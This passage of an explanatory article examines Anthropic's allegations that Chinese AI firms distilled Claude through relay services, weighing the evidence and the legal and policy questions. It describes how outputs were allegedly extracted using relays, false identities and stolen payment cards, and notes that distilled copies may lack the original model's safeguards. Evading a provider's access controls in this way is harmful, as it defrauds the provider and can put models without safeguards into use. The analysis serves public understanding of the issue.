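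Putting a company on the list may not stop it from distilling models. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping China's military, and Anthropic still accused it of a distillation campaign in June 2026. But Zhipu wasn't listed for distillation, so its case doesn't show that a listing for distillation would fail. Foreign policy concerns can also delay or prevent a listing. The Standard reports that the department held off listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

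Government rules that are too broad can also do harm. On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models because it feared that military users in China and other countries would get them. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone and restored access on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions.

### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its June letter also asked Congress to punish them and close loopholes in chip export controls. Anthropic therefore benefits if its numbers alarm people. Outsiders can't check those numbers, because only Anthropic has its request records.

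The best-supported part of Anthropic's account is that relays exist. Team Cymru independently found thousands of servers, and ChinaTalk describes a market that operates openly on shopping sites and social media. Reports from OpenAI and Google support the claim that Chinese companies practise distillation, but both firms share Anthropic's commercial interest.

Readers have to trust Anthropic's attribution to named companies. Anthropic expresses "high confidence" but gives no error rate, and it published only examples of its evidence. The totals are even less certain, because a relay's accounts mix many customers and Anthropic has to decide which requests came from which company. Anthropic also reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build software for its own research, and it's unclear whether the 151 million exchanges include such work. An employee who asks Claude to fix a bug breaks the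 regional rule but isn't necessarily collecting training data.

The number of exchanges measures how much effort the accused companies made, but not how much they gained. Just Security points out that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model, and that the benefit probably varies with the skill copied and the company copying it.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba declined to comment on the June letter, according to Eastland. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) includes no replies to the September accusations. Companies often avoid commenting when they may face sanctions or lawsuits, so their silence doesn't confirm the accusations.

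Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned local developers about these services in June. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, the ministry's concerns included weak encryption, relays that secretly substitute a different model, and relays that keep users' data. The warning didn't address the charge of distillation. It does support Anthropic's claim that relays can save conversations, and it comes from a government with no interest in helping Anthropic.

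### Theft or a breach of terms

Fortune (2026) describes the line between wrongful distillation and standard industry practice as disputed. The training method is the same whether a company distills its own model or a competitor's, so an objection to distilling a competitor's model has to rest on permission, how the company got access, or the resulting harm.

Anthropic's case rests on three points: it forbids customers to train rival models on Claude's answers, the accused companies allegedly used false identities and stolen cards, and a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Critics reply that American companies trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics, and one claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic says its training was fair use, which copyright law permits.

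The law on distillation is unsettled. Just Security notes that no court has decided whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. It considers that a charge of unauthorised computer access fits more directly where someone used fraudulent credentials. Prosecutors would also struggle to bring defendants from China to an American court.

The means of access are easier to judge than the distillation itself. Paying with a stolen card is wrong whatever the buyer does with the answers, and so is sending customers' private conversations to another company without telling them. A company that registered in its own name, paid in full and trained a competing model on the answers would have broken its contract, but whether it would have done anything worse is still disputed. A provider can close such a customer's accounts for breach of contract alone. A government needs a stronger reason to impose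 sanctions, and fraud is more clearly such a reason than distillation is.
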